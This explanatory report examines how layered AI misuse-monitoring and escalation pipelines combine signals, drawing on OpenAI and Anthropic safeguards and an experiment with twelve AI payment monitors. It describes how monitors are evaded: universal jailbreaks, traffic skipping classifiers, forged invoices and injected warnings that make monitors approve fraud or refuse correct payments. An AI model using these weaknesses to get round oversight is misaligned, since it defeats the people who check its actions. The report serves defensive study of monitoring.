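# Where integration fails in multi-layer AI monitoring and escalation pipelines

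## The parts of a monitoring pipeline and the arithmetic of combining signals

AI companies use pipelines of several checks to watch for misuse of their products and harmful actions by their own models. Fast software scans most of the traffic, AI models check part of it more closely, people read a small fraction of that, and a few cases reach a manager who can call the police. A monitor is anything in the pipeline that checks an input, an output or an action and returns a score or a verdict. It may be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), a larger AI model that checks a transcript against a written policy, a fixed rule such as a list of blocked terms, or a person. Each stage of checking is a layer. The combining point is the rule, program, person or office that turns the layers' signals into one decision.

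A pipeline can fail at the point where it combines signals, even when every monitor performs as its builders expected. Whether the layers' errors cancel out or accumulate there depends partly on who sees which information and partly on the arithmetic of combining the signals.

### One conversation, from classifier to police

A user might complain to a chatbot on Monday evening about a former colleague. On Tuesday evening he asks when a certain warehouse is open, and on Wednesday evening he wants help with a short story in which a man takes revenge at work. Each message has an innocent reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of this kind, in which typically no single message reveals the intent and only the wider conversation makes it clear.

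A classifier scores each message. The story gets 0.7 for violence, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program records a flag. It passes the flag, its category and a conversation identifier to the next layer. If the score isn't passed on too, later layers can't distinguish a message at 0.51 from one at 0.99. Monday's and Tuesday's messages scored below the threshold, so they produce no signal. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Anthropic, explains that a classifier reduces an interaction to one number, which makes it hard to find activity that is harmful only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website, for instance, could be part of software testing or advertising fraud.

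The flag triggers a slower AI monitor, which reads the text and returns a category and a verdict. OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check only the topic, and a flag from any of them sends the content to a reasoning model that can block the response. In the example, the AI monitor reads Wednesday's conversation, but it may never see the other two if the user opened a new conversation each evening. It passes on "possible threat" but not how much weight it gave to the reading "this is fiction".

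The case then waits in a review queue, with a category, a priority and often a summary. The summarization system that Sumers and colleagues built compressed interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) into a few hundred, then summarized hundreds of those summaries together. Anthropic staff compared the single-interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. Those are good figures for a varied sample of use, but they don't measure how often a summary keeps the one detail that decides a rare case.

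Next, a human reviewer opens the item. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at behavior over time, with access limited to protect privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that they need this context because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Anthropic's reviewers began with a summary of the user's activity and read the cited prompts, plus a random sample, only if they agreed that the summary pointed to a violation. An omission in the summary could therefore end a case before anyone opened the original text. The reviewer's output is also short: dismiss, ban or escalate, perhaps with a note. After a dismissal, the reviewer's doubts are lost unless the pipeline stores them for the next flag on the same account.

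Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, time or information. OpenAI investigates escalated cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overseer needs two things to intervene: enough understanding to recognize that action is necessary, and enough control to take it. An escalation path can split these between two people. The manager who has the authority to call the police may have read only a note from the reviewer, who has read the text but lacks that authority.

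A referral is an escalation to an outside body, usually the police. The police receive account details, some excerpts and the company's assessment. They are unlikely to learn how often such assessments are wrong, and the company does not know what the police already have on file about the person.

### Error rates and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless case, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor reads.

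These definitions leave open how to score the answer "send this to a person", which some monitors can also give. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule engine and four AI judges on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, and scored that answer as a catch in one analysis and a miss in another. Changing the scoring reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right scoring depends on whether a person is actually available to take the case, which a monitor's recall figure alone doesn't show.

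Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000. This rate is invented but plausible, since OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would violate its harassment policy. Two monitors, A and B, each read every conversation. Each flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

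Monitor A alone flags 90 harmful conversations (90% of 100) and 9,999 harmless ones (1% of 999,900), so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%. About 99% of its flags are wrong, even though it errs on only 1% of harmless conversations, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one.

### Three ways of counting flags

The simplest rules for combining signals count how many monitors flag. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how sensor networks merge their reports, treats the common ones as versions of a single rule, which is to act when at least k of the n monitors flag. If k = 1, any flag is enough. If k = n, all the monitors must flag, and majority voting falls between the two.

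The results below assume that A and B err independently. This means that among harmful conversations, B is equally likely to miss one whether or not A misses it, and among harmless conversations, the same holds for false alarms.

Under the "any flag" rule, a harmful conversation escapes review only if both monitors miss it. The chance of that is 10% × 10% = 1%, so the rule catches 99 of the 100. A harmless conversation stays out of the queue only if neither monitor flags it, and the chance of that is 99% × 99% = 98.01%. The other 1.99% of the 999,900 harmless conversations are 19,898 false alarms, so 19,997 cases go to review in total.

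The "both must flag" rule catches 81 of the 100 harmful conversations (90% × 90%). False alarms fall to about 100 (1% × 1% of 999,900). About 181 cases go to review, and 45% of them are harmful.

A pipeline may apply "both must flag" even if no one chose that rule. If monitor B reads only what A has flagged, and a case moves on only if B also flags it, the result is the same 181 cases. Companies have a good reason to build pipelines this way, since the slow and expensive monitor then reads about 10,000 conversations a day instead of a million. But no later stage can recover the ten harmful conversations that A missed.

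Adding a third independent monitor with the same error rates makes it possible to require flags from at least two of the three. When all three monitors respond, this rule catches 97 harmful conversations with 298 false alarms. If one times out and the rule still requires two flags, both remaining monitors must flag, and recall falls from 97% to 81% even though no monitor has changed. Abdelkader and colleagues note that the threshold has to change when verdicts are missing.

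### What reviewers have time to read

Suppose the company's reviewers can read 500 cases a day. The "any flag" queue holds 19,997 cases, 99 of them harmful conversations. If reviewers pick at random, they read 2.5% of the queue and see two or three harmful conversations a day on average. The "both must flag" queue holds 181 cases, so they can read all of it and see all 81 harmful conversations it contains. Although the "any flag" rule has higher recall, reviewers see far fewer harmful conversations under it because they can't read the whole queue.

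With monitor A alone, a random 500 of its 10,089 flags would yield four or five harmful conversations. Adding monitor B under the "any flag" rule raised the software's recall from 90% to 99% but cut the number of harmful conversations reviewers find nearly by half. Even this assumes that reviewers stay equally alert through hundreds of harmless cases, which is doubtful because of alert fatigue, the decline in attention under many false alarms.

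The weak point is picking cases at random. If reviewers start with the 181 cases that both monitors flagged, they can read all of them and have 319 reviews left for the 19,816 cases with one flag, of which 18 are harmful. Those 319 reviews find about 0.3 harmful conversations a day on average, so the total stays at about 81. The queue can only be ordered this way if each item shows how many monitors flagged it. If the combining point passes on only "flagged", that count, the most useful information it received, is lost.

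Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. People can hardly review that many carefully. A central combining point with access to every report generally detects best, as Abdelkader and colleagues write of sensor networks, but it also creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

### Adding up the evidence

Counting flags gives every monitor equal weight. A better rule weighs each verdict by its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the monitor gives that verdict on harmful cases divided by the rate on harmless ones. If A flags a case, the ratio is 90% / 1% = 90. If A doesn't flag it, the ratio is 10% / 99%, or about 0.1.

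When the monitors' errors are independent, these ratios multiply. Before any monitor runs, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. If two monitors flag it, the odds are multiplied by 90 × 90 = 8,100, which gives 8,100 to 9,999, or a probability of 45%. If one flags it and the other doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 90 × 0.101 = 9.1, which gives roughly 1 to 1,100.

Since adding is more convenient than multiplying, the usual form takes logarithms. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best possible rule of this kind for a given set of yes-or-no detectors. In the terms used here, the score of a case is a sum over all monitors:

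- for each monitor that flags, add ln(recall / false-alarm rate);
- for each monitor that does not flag, add ln((1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)).

The case goes forward if the sum exceeds a threshold. For A and B, a flag adds 4.5 and a silence subtracts 2.3. With only two monitors of equal quality, the sum depends only on how many of them flag, so the only choice left is the threshold. If missing a harmful case is 1,000 times as bad as reading a harmless one, reviewers should see cases with odds of harm above 1 to 1,000. A case with a single flag, at 1 to 1,100, falls just short. If missing a harmful case is 2,000 times as bad, a single flag is enough. The choice between "both must flag" and "any flag" therefore depends on how much worse a missed harmful case is than an unnecessary review.

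Weighing signals is most useful when monitors are unequal. For example, a narrow blocklist might catch only 30% of harmful conversations but flag just one harmless conversation in 10,000. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 3,000 and adds 8.0 to the log-odds of harm, nearly as much as flags from A and B together. The absence of a flag subtracts only 0.4. Counting flags would treat the blocklist and A equally, even though a flag from the blocklist alone means a 23% chance of harm and a flag from A alone means 0.9%.

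The rule needs inputs that a company may not have. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists them as each detector's error rates, the base rate and how serious each kind of mistake is. A company can do without the last two by setting a limit on false alarms and catching as much as possible within it, which suits a team that can read only 500 cases. The error rates are harder to get. Appeals give some idea of the false alarms. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months and overturned 42,000 bans. There is no similar source of complaints about harmful conversations that nobody flagged, so teams usually estimate recall from test sets.

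Abdelkader and colleagues stress that the rule is optimal only for combining verdicts, after each detector has reduced its observations to a yes or a no. A combining point that received the original scores could do better.

### When monitors fail together

These calculations assume that the monitors' misses are independent, which is unlikely when both monitors read the same conversation. Suppose A and B share a blind spot, such as a language neither handles well or a product neither covers, and 5 of the 100 harmful conversations fall in it. Each monitor still has a recall of 90%, so each catches 90 of the 95 visible cases and misses 5, or 5.3%. If those remaining misses are independent, both monitors miss 95 × 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 0.3 of a case. Together with the 5 in the blind spot, the pair misses about 5.3 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if all misses were independent. A third monitor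 with the same recall and blind spot would reduce the figure to 5.01, and adding more could not bring it below 5.

Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem, since each still scores 90%. Yang found this effect in two AI judges. Each missed 10.5% of the actions it should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

False alarms can coincide as well. In the extreme case, monitor B copies A, so both flag the same 90 harmful and 9,999 harmless conversations. A conversation with two flags then has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. Anyone who applies the independent formula will still compute a likelihood ratio of 8,100 instead of the true 90, and will report a 45% chance. Milder overlap also lowers precision sharply. For example, crime fiction might set off both monitors, so that B flags one in ten of A's false alarms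 instead of the one in a hundred expected under independence. The "both must flag" queue then grows from 181 cases to 1,081, and its precision drops from 45% to 7.5%.

| How the errors relate | Rule | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance that a flagged case is harmful | Harmful cases seen in 500 random reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any flag | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
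| Independent | Both must flag | 81 | 100 | 45% | 81 (all cases read) |
| 5% of harmful cases invisible to both | Any flag | 95 | 19,898 | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| 5% of harmful cases invisible to both | Both must flag | 85 | 100 | 46% | 85 (all cases read) |
| B shares a tenth of A's false alarms | Both must flag | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 37 |
| B copies A | Either rule | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 4.5 |

The shared blind spot hurts "any flag" and slightly helps "both must flag", because monitors that miss the same cases also catch the same cases. "Both must flag" fails when the monitors share false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a small experiment that paired a monitor of a language model's internal features with a hand-written grammatical rule. Requiring both to fire removed every false alarm, since the two never raised one on the same sentence, while accepting either did no better than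 the feature monitor alone. The paper concludes that "any flag" is worth having when monitors miss different cases, and "both must flag" when they raise false alarms on different cases.

A rule that fires when at least two of three monitors flag gives the same result as a single monitor if one of the three copies another. If monitor C copies monitor A, then whenever A flags, C does too, and the rule fires. When A doesn't flag, neither does C, so a flag from monitor B isn't enough to fire the rule.

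*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to detectors whose errors correlate. The extended rule needs the correlation for every pair of detectors, every group of three and so on up to the full set, once for harmful cases and once for harmless ones. Ten monitors form 1,013 such groups. A company that has 100 harmful conversations a day, and knows about only some of them, has little hope of estimating so many correlations.

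It is more practical to ask what makes monitors fail together. Difficult cases alone can do this, even when the monitors were built separately. Shared training is another cause, so OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. But the model and the classifiers still read the same text, so they share a source, meaning an independent record or body of evidence that a monitor reads, such as a conversation, an account's history or a report from another user. Zanolini (2026) writes in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that three AI judges sharing one document "are one monitor counted three times".

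### What to ask of a real pipeline

In a real incident, unlike a worked example, the investigator isn't given the error rates and has to work backwards from what happened. It helps to ask who or what combined the signals, which may have been a formula, a tired reviewer, an office that was responsible only on paper, or nobody. The investigator also needs to know what evidence the layers shared, because five layers that read the same transcript may deserve little more trust than one. Finally, the investigator needs to find where the signal was lost. Perhaps no monitor read the harmful conversation, or the monitors read it and missed the harm. A flag may have sat unread in a queue of 20,000, or reached someone who understood it but had no power to act. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since adding reviewers would help with the queue but not if no monitor had read the conversation.

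## How OpenAI and Anthropic say they combine misuse signals

OpenAI and Anthropic combine misuse signals differently as a case moves through the pipeline. Fixed rules and models handle single messages, accounts that cross a threshold go to review, and people make many of the most serious decisions. The companies describe some of these handovers in detail and others only briefly.

The harm a weak stage does depends on how it connects to the other stages. Two stages are in series when the second checks only what the first passes on, so both must flag the traffic before the system acts. They are in parallel when each checks the traffic independently and either can trigger action, so one flag is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a mix of the two arrangements.

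### OpenAI's two-stage filter

OpenAI uses a two-stage filter for biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse. Fast topic classifiers pass content to a reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. For some models, the first stage includes classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. The safety reasoner then assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

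OpenAI combines signals first with a fixed rule and then with a model. The topic classifiers run in parallel, and if any of them flags a request, the reasoner model reviews it. A needless flag on a student's question about vaccines takes only some of the reasoner's time, so OpenAI can set the classifiers to flag generously. But if no classifier flags a dangerous request as biology, it never reaches the reasoner.

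In July 2026 OpenAI added a faster safeguard for higher-risk uses of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If classifiers detect activations that suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check evaluates it, then blocks it or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one. OpenAI kept both this safeguard and the two-stage filter for GPT-6 Astra in September.

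OpenAI published the overall recall of the GPT-5.6 filter, along with separate figures for prompts and for the model's responses. The last column below, calculated from the separate figures, shows what the overall recall would be if the prompt and response checks missed cases independently.

| Domain | Prompts | Responses | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
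| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The overall figures fit a rule under which a flag on either the prompt or the response is enough. They can't be averages, because they are higher than both of their parts. If that is the rule, and all three figures come from the same cases, the two checks miss many of the same cybersecurity cases. Out of 100 harmful cases, the response check misses about 20, and the prompt check catches fewer than one of those, although it catches 75 of the full 100. In biology, the prompt check catches about half of what the response check misses. The same classifiers and reasoner check both prompts and responses, which may explain much of the overlap in misses.

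OpenAI built the test set to be hard. It contains borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in real use. Recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher. But real cases can enter such a set only after someone has found them, so it probably underrepresents the kinds of misuse that every layer misses.

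These figures measure the topic classifiers and the reasoner together. Their combined recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifiers pass on, multiplied by the share of those that the reasoner catches. The 80.6% for cybersecurity could come from classifiers that pass on 80.6% of harmful cases to a reasoner that catches all of them, from classifiers that pass on every harmful case to a reasoner that catches 80.6%, or from two stages at about 90% each. Better topic classifiers would raise recall in the first case but not in the second.

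### Refusals as a parallel layer

The model is also trained to refuse, so dangerous help reaches the user only if the model gives it and the filter fails to block it. Without the filter, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 5.7% of the most severe biology test prompts unsafely. The filter missed 5.2% of its own test cases. If the two layers failed independently, about 0.3% of severe requests would get through (5.7% × 5.2%).

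That estimate is optimistic. The two percentages come from different test sets, and a request worded so that the model doesn't recognize the danger may also get past the filter. An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave much less favorable results. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%, according to OpenAI. These numbers don't directly contradict OpenAI's recall figures, since SecureBio drew its own line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and noted that the answers Sol gave varied in risk. Part of the gap is probably a disagreement about what counts as harmful, which no rule for combining signals can settle.

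Catching more also meant refusing more harmless requests. The share that got an answer fell from 99% with Sol to 95.3% with Astra.

Parallel layers can also hide each other's failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused the requests in one biology benchmark when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time, so a test of the whole system would have missed the model's low refusal rate. SecureBio found the problem because it could test the layers separately, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers.

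### One message and a long campaign

OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a person who gets one answer past the safeguards will still face them at the next step. It therefore doesn't rely on catching every message. For biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way.

The argument holds as long as misses are mostly random. If a system flags each harmful step with a probability of 80.6%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of ten steps is about 1 in 13 million. But someone who has found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests, can use it at every step, so the misses are no longer independent.

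OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks, each involving up to hundreds of actions. The model completed 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with the safeguards running. That is a large reduction, but 10% is still far more than a series of independent checks would have let through. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%, though this applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expects to find more like those OpenAI has fixed.

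### From messages to accounts

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, which a filter that checks one exchange at a time can't detect. For conversations about violence and self-harm, OpenAI has a safeguard called safety context that combines safety signals from several conversations. The GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't explain how OpenAI weighs those signals or how long it keeps them.

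For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI groups signals by account. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to a manual one. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold's value or the formula for measuring risk. It says only that it uses a variety of signals and that thresholds differ between products and change over time. It isn't clear, for example, whether ten weak flags count for more than one strong flag.

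The result of this review can change how the earlier layers work. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, limit its access to advanced capabilities, or ban it. It can also invite the user to apply to a program for vetted researchers, who get more permissive settings. GPT-6 Astra itself refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and the monitors read more context. A weak early signal therefore has some value even without a ban, because it lowers the threshold for the next flag. But if OpenAI wrongly flags a legitimate security researcher early on, the model is more likely to refuse that researcher's later requests.

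Combining misuse signals requires knowing which messages come from the same person. Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product, and that company can choose whether to send a "safety identifier" for each user. Without one, signals from thousands of people can be attributed to a single business account. A separate OpenAI monitor, which checks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, has a similar limit. If requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, it can still raise alerts, but it can't join the requests into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

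### When people decide

OpenAI describes a larger role for people in cases of possible violence. Its automated tools include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. OpenAI doesn't specify how the tools' signals combine into a flag, or whether a signal from one tool is enough to raise one.

From there, a human reviewer combines the signals. The reviewer can find a violation, send the case for more detailed human review, lower its priority, or dismiss it. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult escalated cases, including decisions about whether to tell the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, software and reviewers together can also alert the parent to signs of acute distress.

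Human reviewers see only the conversations that automated tools flag, so they can correct false alarms but can't catch misuse that every tool missed. Lowering a case's priority is also risky, because in a queue that never empties, it may amount to dismissing the case without having to justify the decision.

### Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement team

Anthropic's generally released models also run with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes for prohibited cyber activity. The response to a flag depends on the model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The classifier's verdict is where the signals are combined. A false alarm gives the user a weaker answer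 instead of none, so Anthropic can justify a lower threshold for flagging than if every flag ended the conversation.

In 2025 Anthropic also described "more powerful offline classifiers" that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These run outside the live exchange, so they can be slower, but they can't take back an answer the user has already received. If they run on all stored conversations, they work in parallel with the real-time classifiers and can catch what those miss, but if they run only on conversations selected by a check that uses less compute, they will miss whatever that check fails to select.

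A stronger second stage can also discard true positives. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that a second stage in the monitoring of the company's own agents cut false alarms about 185-fold but discarded most of the true positives in two cases.

Anthropic's largest known gap was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms through which it collects human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with access to these platforms at roughly 50,000. As thezvi explains, the traffic went through unchecked because it carried an "internal use" flag. In effect, the flag was a first stage in series with the classifiers, and its recall for this traffic was zero. Testing the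 classifiers wouldn't have revealed the gap, but comparing the number of exchanges served with the number that received a classifier score might have.

Stored records can partly make up for this. When a few contractors got unrestricted access to another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and concluded that the risk was low.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated page, describes using both automation and human review to make decisions about accounts. Rules and thresholds trigger automated actions and reviews, and staff queue human reviews to decide edge cases and audit the automated systems. The audits can help find missed misuse only if reviewers also sample conversations that the classifiers passed as harmless, because flagged conversations can reveal only false alarms.

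Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates organized misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. The team used what it learned to strengthen safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Investigators combine the evidence in these cases and can connect messages that look unremarkable individually.

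| Handover | Combining point | What could still catch a case missed here |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: topic classifiers to safety reasoner | Fixed rule: any flag | The model's own refusal |
| OpenAI: safety reasoner to block | A model | Refusal, or account review if other signals build up |
| OpenAI: account signals to review | Threshold, value undisclosed | Stricter checks on later messages, if the account is already under them |
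| OpenAI: flagged violence case to ban or investigation | A person | A later flag on the same account |
| Anthropic: real-time classifier to weaker model | Classifier verdict | Offline classifiers, if they read the conversation |
| Anthropic: account signals to action or review | Rules and thresholds, values undisclosed | Threat Intelligence investigations |
| Anthropic: review queue to decision | A person | A later flag on the same account |

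### Missing figures and the case for secrecy

OpenAI's recall figures cover only the automated filter, and its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't contain the numbers needed to calculate how many harmful cases lead to a review, a ban or a call to the police. Neither OpenAI's April 2026 account of its review process nor Anthropic's older page gives the length of the review queue, the time to a decision, or how often two reviewers agree on the same case. Anthropic's counts of bans and successful appeals don't show how long dangerous cases waited or how many of them reviewers closed by mistake.

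The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, which OpenAI says it has not published in full because it contains information that could help attackers. OpenAI also keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private because the scenarios themselves could be dangerous, though it has shown them to selected outside experts.

The UK institute's results support that reason. Its testers often succeeded within hours, but they had the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's written reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged, none of which a real attacker would have. The case for secrecy is weaker for figures about the human stages. An attacker might use the average decision time to estimate roughly how long an account will last, but the rate of agreement between reviewers probably wouldn't help anyone get past a classifier.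 OpenAI already gives outside testers confidential access to its automated layers, and it could let an auditor examine the review queue on similar terms.

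## An experiment with twelve AI monitors and one decision

Companies can't easily measure how often their layers miss the same harmful case, but an experimenter who invents the cases knows the right answer to each one. In October 2026, Zanolini, an independent researcher, used this approach to study whether a company should make a payment, a narrower decision than those OpenAI and Anthropic face. Zanolini gave AI monitors different evidence, recorded which of them made mistakes on the same cases, and applied several combining rules to the recorded verdicts.

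### Four models and three records

An AI agent proposes a payment, specifying the recipient, account number, amount and reference, and attaches a short justification of why the payment is due. The user's request names the supplier but gives neither the account nor the amount, so a monitor has to check those against a record. Three records each contain enough information to check the payment: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal.

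The twelve monitors form a grid with four rows and three columns. Each row is a small language model: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 3.5 9B from Alibaba, Gemma 4 E4B from Google or Ministral 3 8B from Mistral. Each column is one of the records, or sources, so each model appears three times, once with each source. Every monitor reads the request, the proposed payment and the justification, but only the source in its own column. It then approves or refuses the payment. A program called the gateway collects the verdicts, applies a combining rule and either makes the payment or doesn't.

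Suppose the agent proposes to pay a supplier 1,200 euros, but the account number belongs to an attacker, who has altered the invoice to match. Llama and the three other monitors that read the invoice find that the payment matches it and approve. The eight monitors that read the accounting entry or the portal find a different account number and refuse. The gateway has four approvals, all based on the invoice.

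The payment may be correct and all three records sound, while the justification, which all twelve monitors read, contains a false warning against paying. Under one attack in the experiment, each of the nine monitors running Llama, Qwen and Ministral refused at least half of the correct payments, while the three Gemma monitors mostly approved them. When all nine refuse and the Gemma monitors approve, the gateway has three approvals, one from each source.

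A rule that only counts votes can't decide both payments correctly. The fraud has four approvals and the correct payment has three, so any threshold low enough to approve the correct payment also approves the fraud. Giving Gemma's votes more weight would separate these two cases, but another misleading text fooled Gemma, Qwen and Ministral and left only Llama approving. Counting sources works in all of these cases, because the fraud has approvals from one source and the correct payment has approvals from three.

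### Frauds and false refusals

Zanolini began with a pilot of 2,200 items. Most paired a payment with one of 54 kinds of attack meant to make the monitors approve a fraud or refuse a correct payment. Forty items contained no attack: 20 plain frauds and 20 correct payments. No monitor approved any of these frauds or refused more than 3 of the correct payments. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if it worked on at least half of the payments.

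Zanolini pre-registered the pilot, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before querying any model. The pilot tested a theory from distributed computing, the study of systems of many computers, some of which may fail. The theory starts from a list of the groups of machines that can fail together. If two groups on the list together include every machine, no rule can be both safe and workable. The pilot's list contained two such groups, so under the pre-registered criteria the planned larger study did not go ahead.

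The theory needs only one list because it assumes that a faulty computer can err in either direction, but which monitors an attack could fool together depended on the direction of the error. The groups that could be fooled into approving a fraud were exactly the three columns of the grid, with four monitors in each. The groups that could be fooled into refusing a correct payment had eight to ten members and spread across all three sources. The two groups that had stopped the study could be fooled into refusing a correct payment but not into approving a fraud.

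Because this explanation came after the data, a confirmation study tested it on new payments with stronger attacks, again with hypotheses fixed in advance. The study collected 111,752 verdicts on 6,560 items. The approving groups were the same three columns. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud items, the attack fooled only monitors in a single column.

Part of this result follows from the design, since a forged invoice can't fool a monitor that never reads the invoice. The design doesn't explain why other attacks rarely worked. A misleading justification could have persuaded monitors in every column to approve a fraud, but in the pilot such texts produced one fraud approval in 4,320 verdicts. In the confirmation, the most effective justification got its target to approve 8.3% of the frauds on which the attacker had refined it.

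This is probably because a monitor has to overlook a mismatch in the record to approve a fraud, but only has to believe a warning to refuse a correct payment. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the twelve monitors, no model refused more than 6.7% of the correct payments under any of these attacks. This shows that the false refusals came from the justification, but not that the models can resist such texts, because they no longer saw them.

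How easily a warning worked depended on the model. Of 38 attacks that aimed to block payments by persuading one or two of the models, all worked on Ministral, 17 on Qwen, 9 on Llama and none on Gemma, the smallest of the four. It made little difference which model the attacker had targeted. But the text that left only Llama approving, which Zanolini had carried over from the pilot, did persuade Gemma.

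Zanolini also examined what predicted which monitors failed together. Across the 66 pairs of monitors, sharing a source had a rank correlation of 0.698 with how strongly the monitors' errors coincided under attack. This is close to the maximum of about 0.77 that a yes-or-no property like this one can reach on these pairs. Running the same model had a correlation of 0.010. Its correlation was only 0.171 even for false refusals alone, where Zanolini had expected the model to matter more than the source.

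The monitors' errors on ordinary payments also didn't predict which of them would fail together under attack. Across pairs of monitors, the rate of shared errors without an attack had a correlation of −0.113 with the rate under attack. A company that tested its monitors only on everyday cases would not have learned which ones an attacker could fool together.

### Comparing the rules at equal safety

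A rule can avoid every fraud by refusing every payment, so a fair comparison has to hold safety constant. For each type of rule, Zanolini used half of the attacks to find the settings that blocked the fewest correct payments while approving at most 1% of fraudulent ones, then tested those settings on the other half. The strongest voting rule weighted each monitor's vote by its accuracy, much like the weighted sum that Chair and Varshney derived for independent detectors.

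| Combining rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

Most of the test items contained attacks, so a majority vote would not block 57% of payments on an ordinary day. The majority vote does badly in this test because an attack on one source produces only four wrong approvals, while a false warning can produce ten wrong refusals. Requiring seven approvals gives the company more protection against fraud than it needs and makes payments easy to block. Requiring all twelve is the same as the "any flag" rule, since a single refusal stops the payment.

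Counting sources beat the weighted vote by 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.8. In each of four further tests, Zanolini tuned the rules without the attacks aimed at one model, then tested them on those attacks. Counting sources still did better in all four, but by only 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of them the gap was below the 5 points that the study had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The size of the advantage therefore depends on which attacks were used to tune the weighted vote.

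An attacker who knows the rule can do more damage. By choosing the most effective of the 84 kinds of attack in the confirmation, they could block 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a majority vote.

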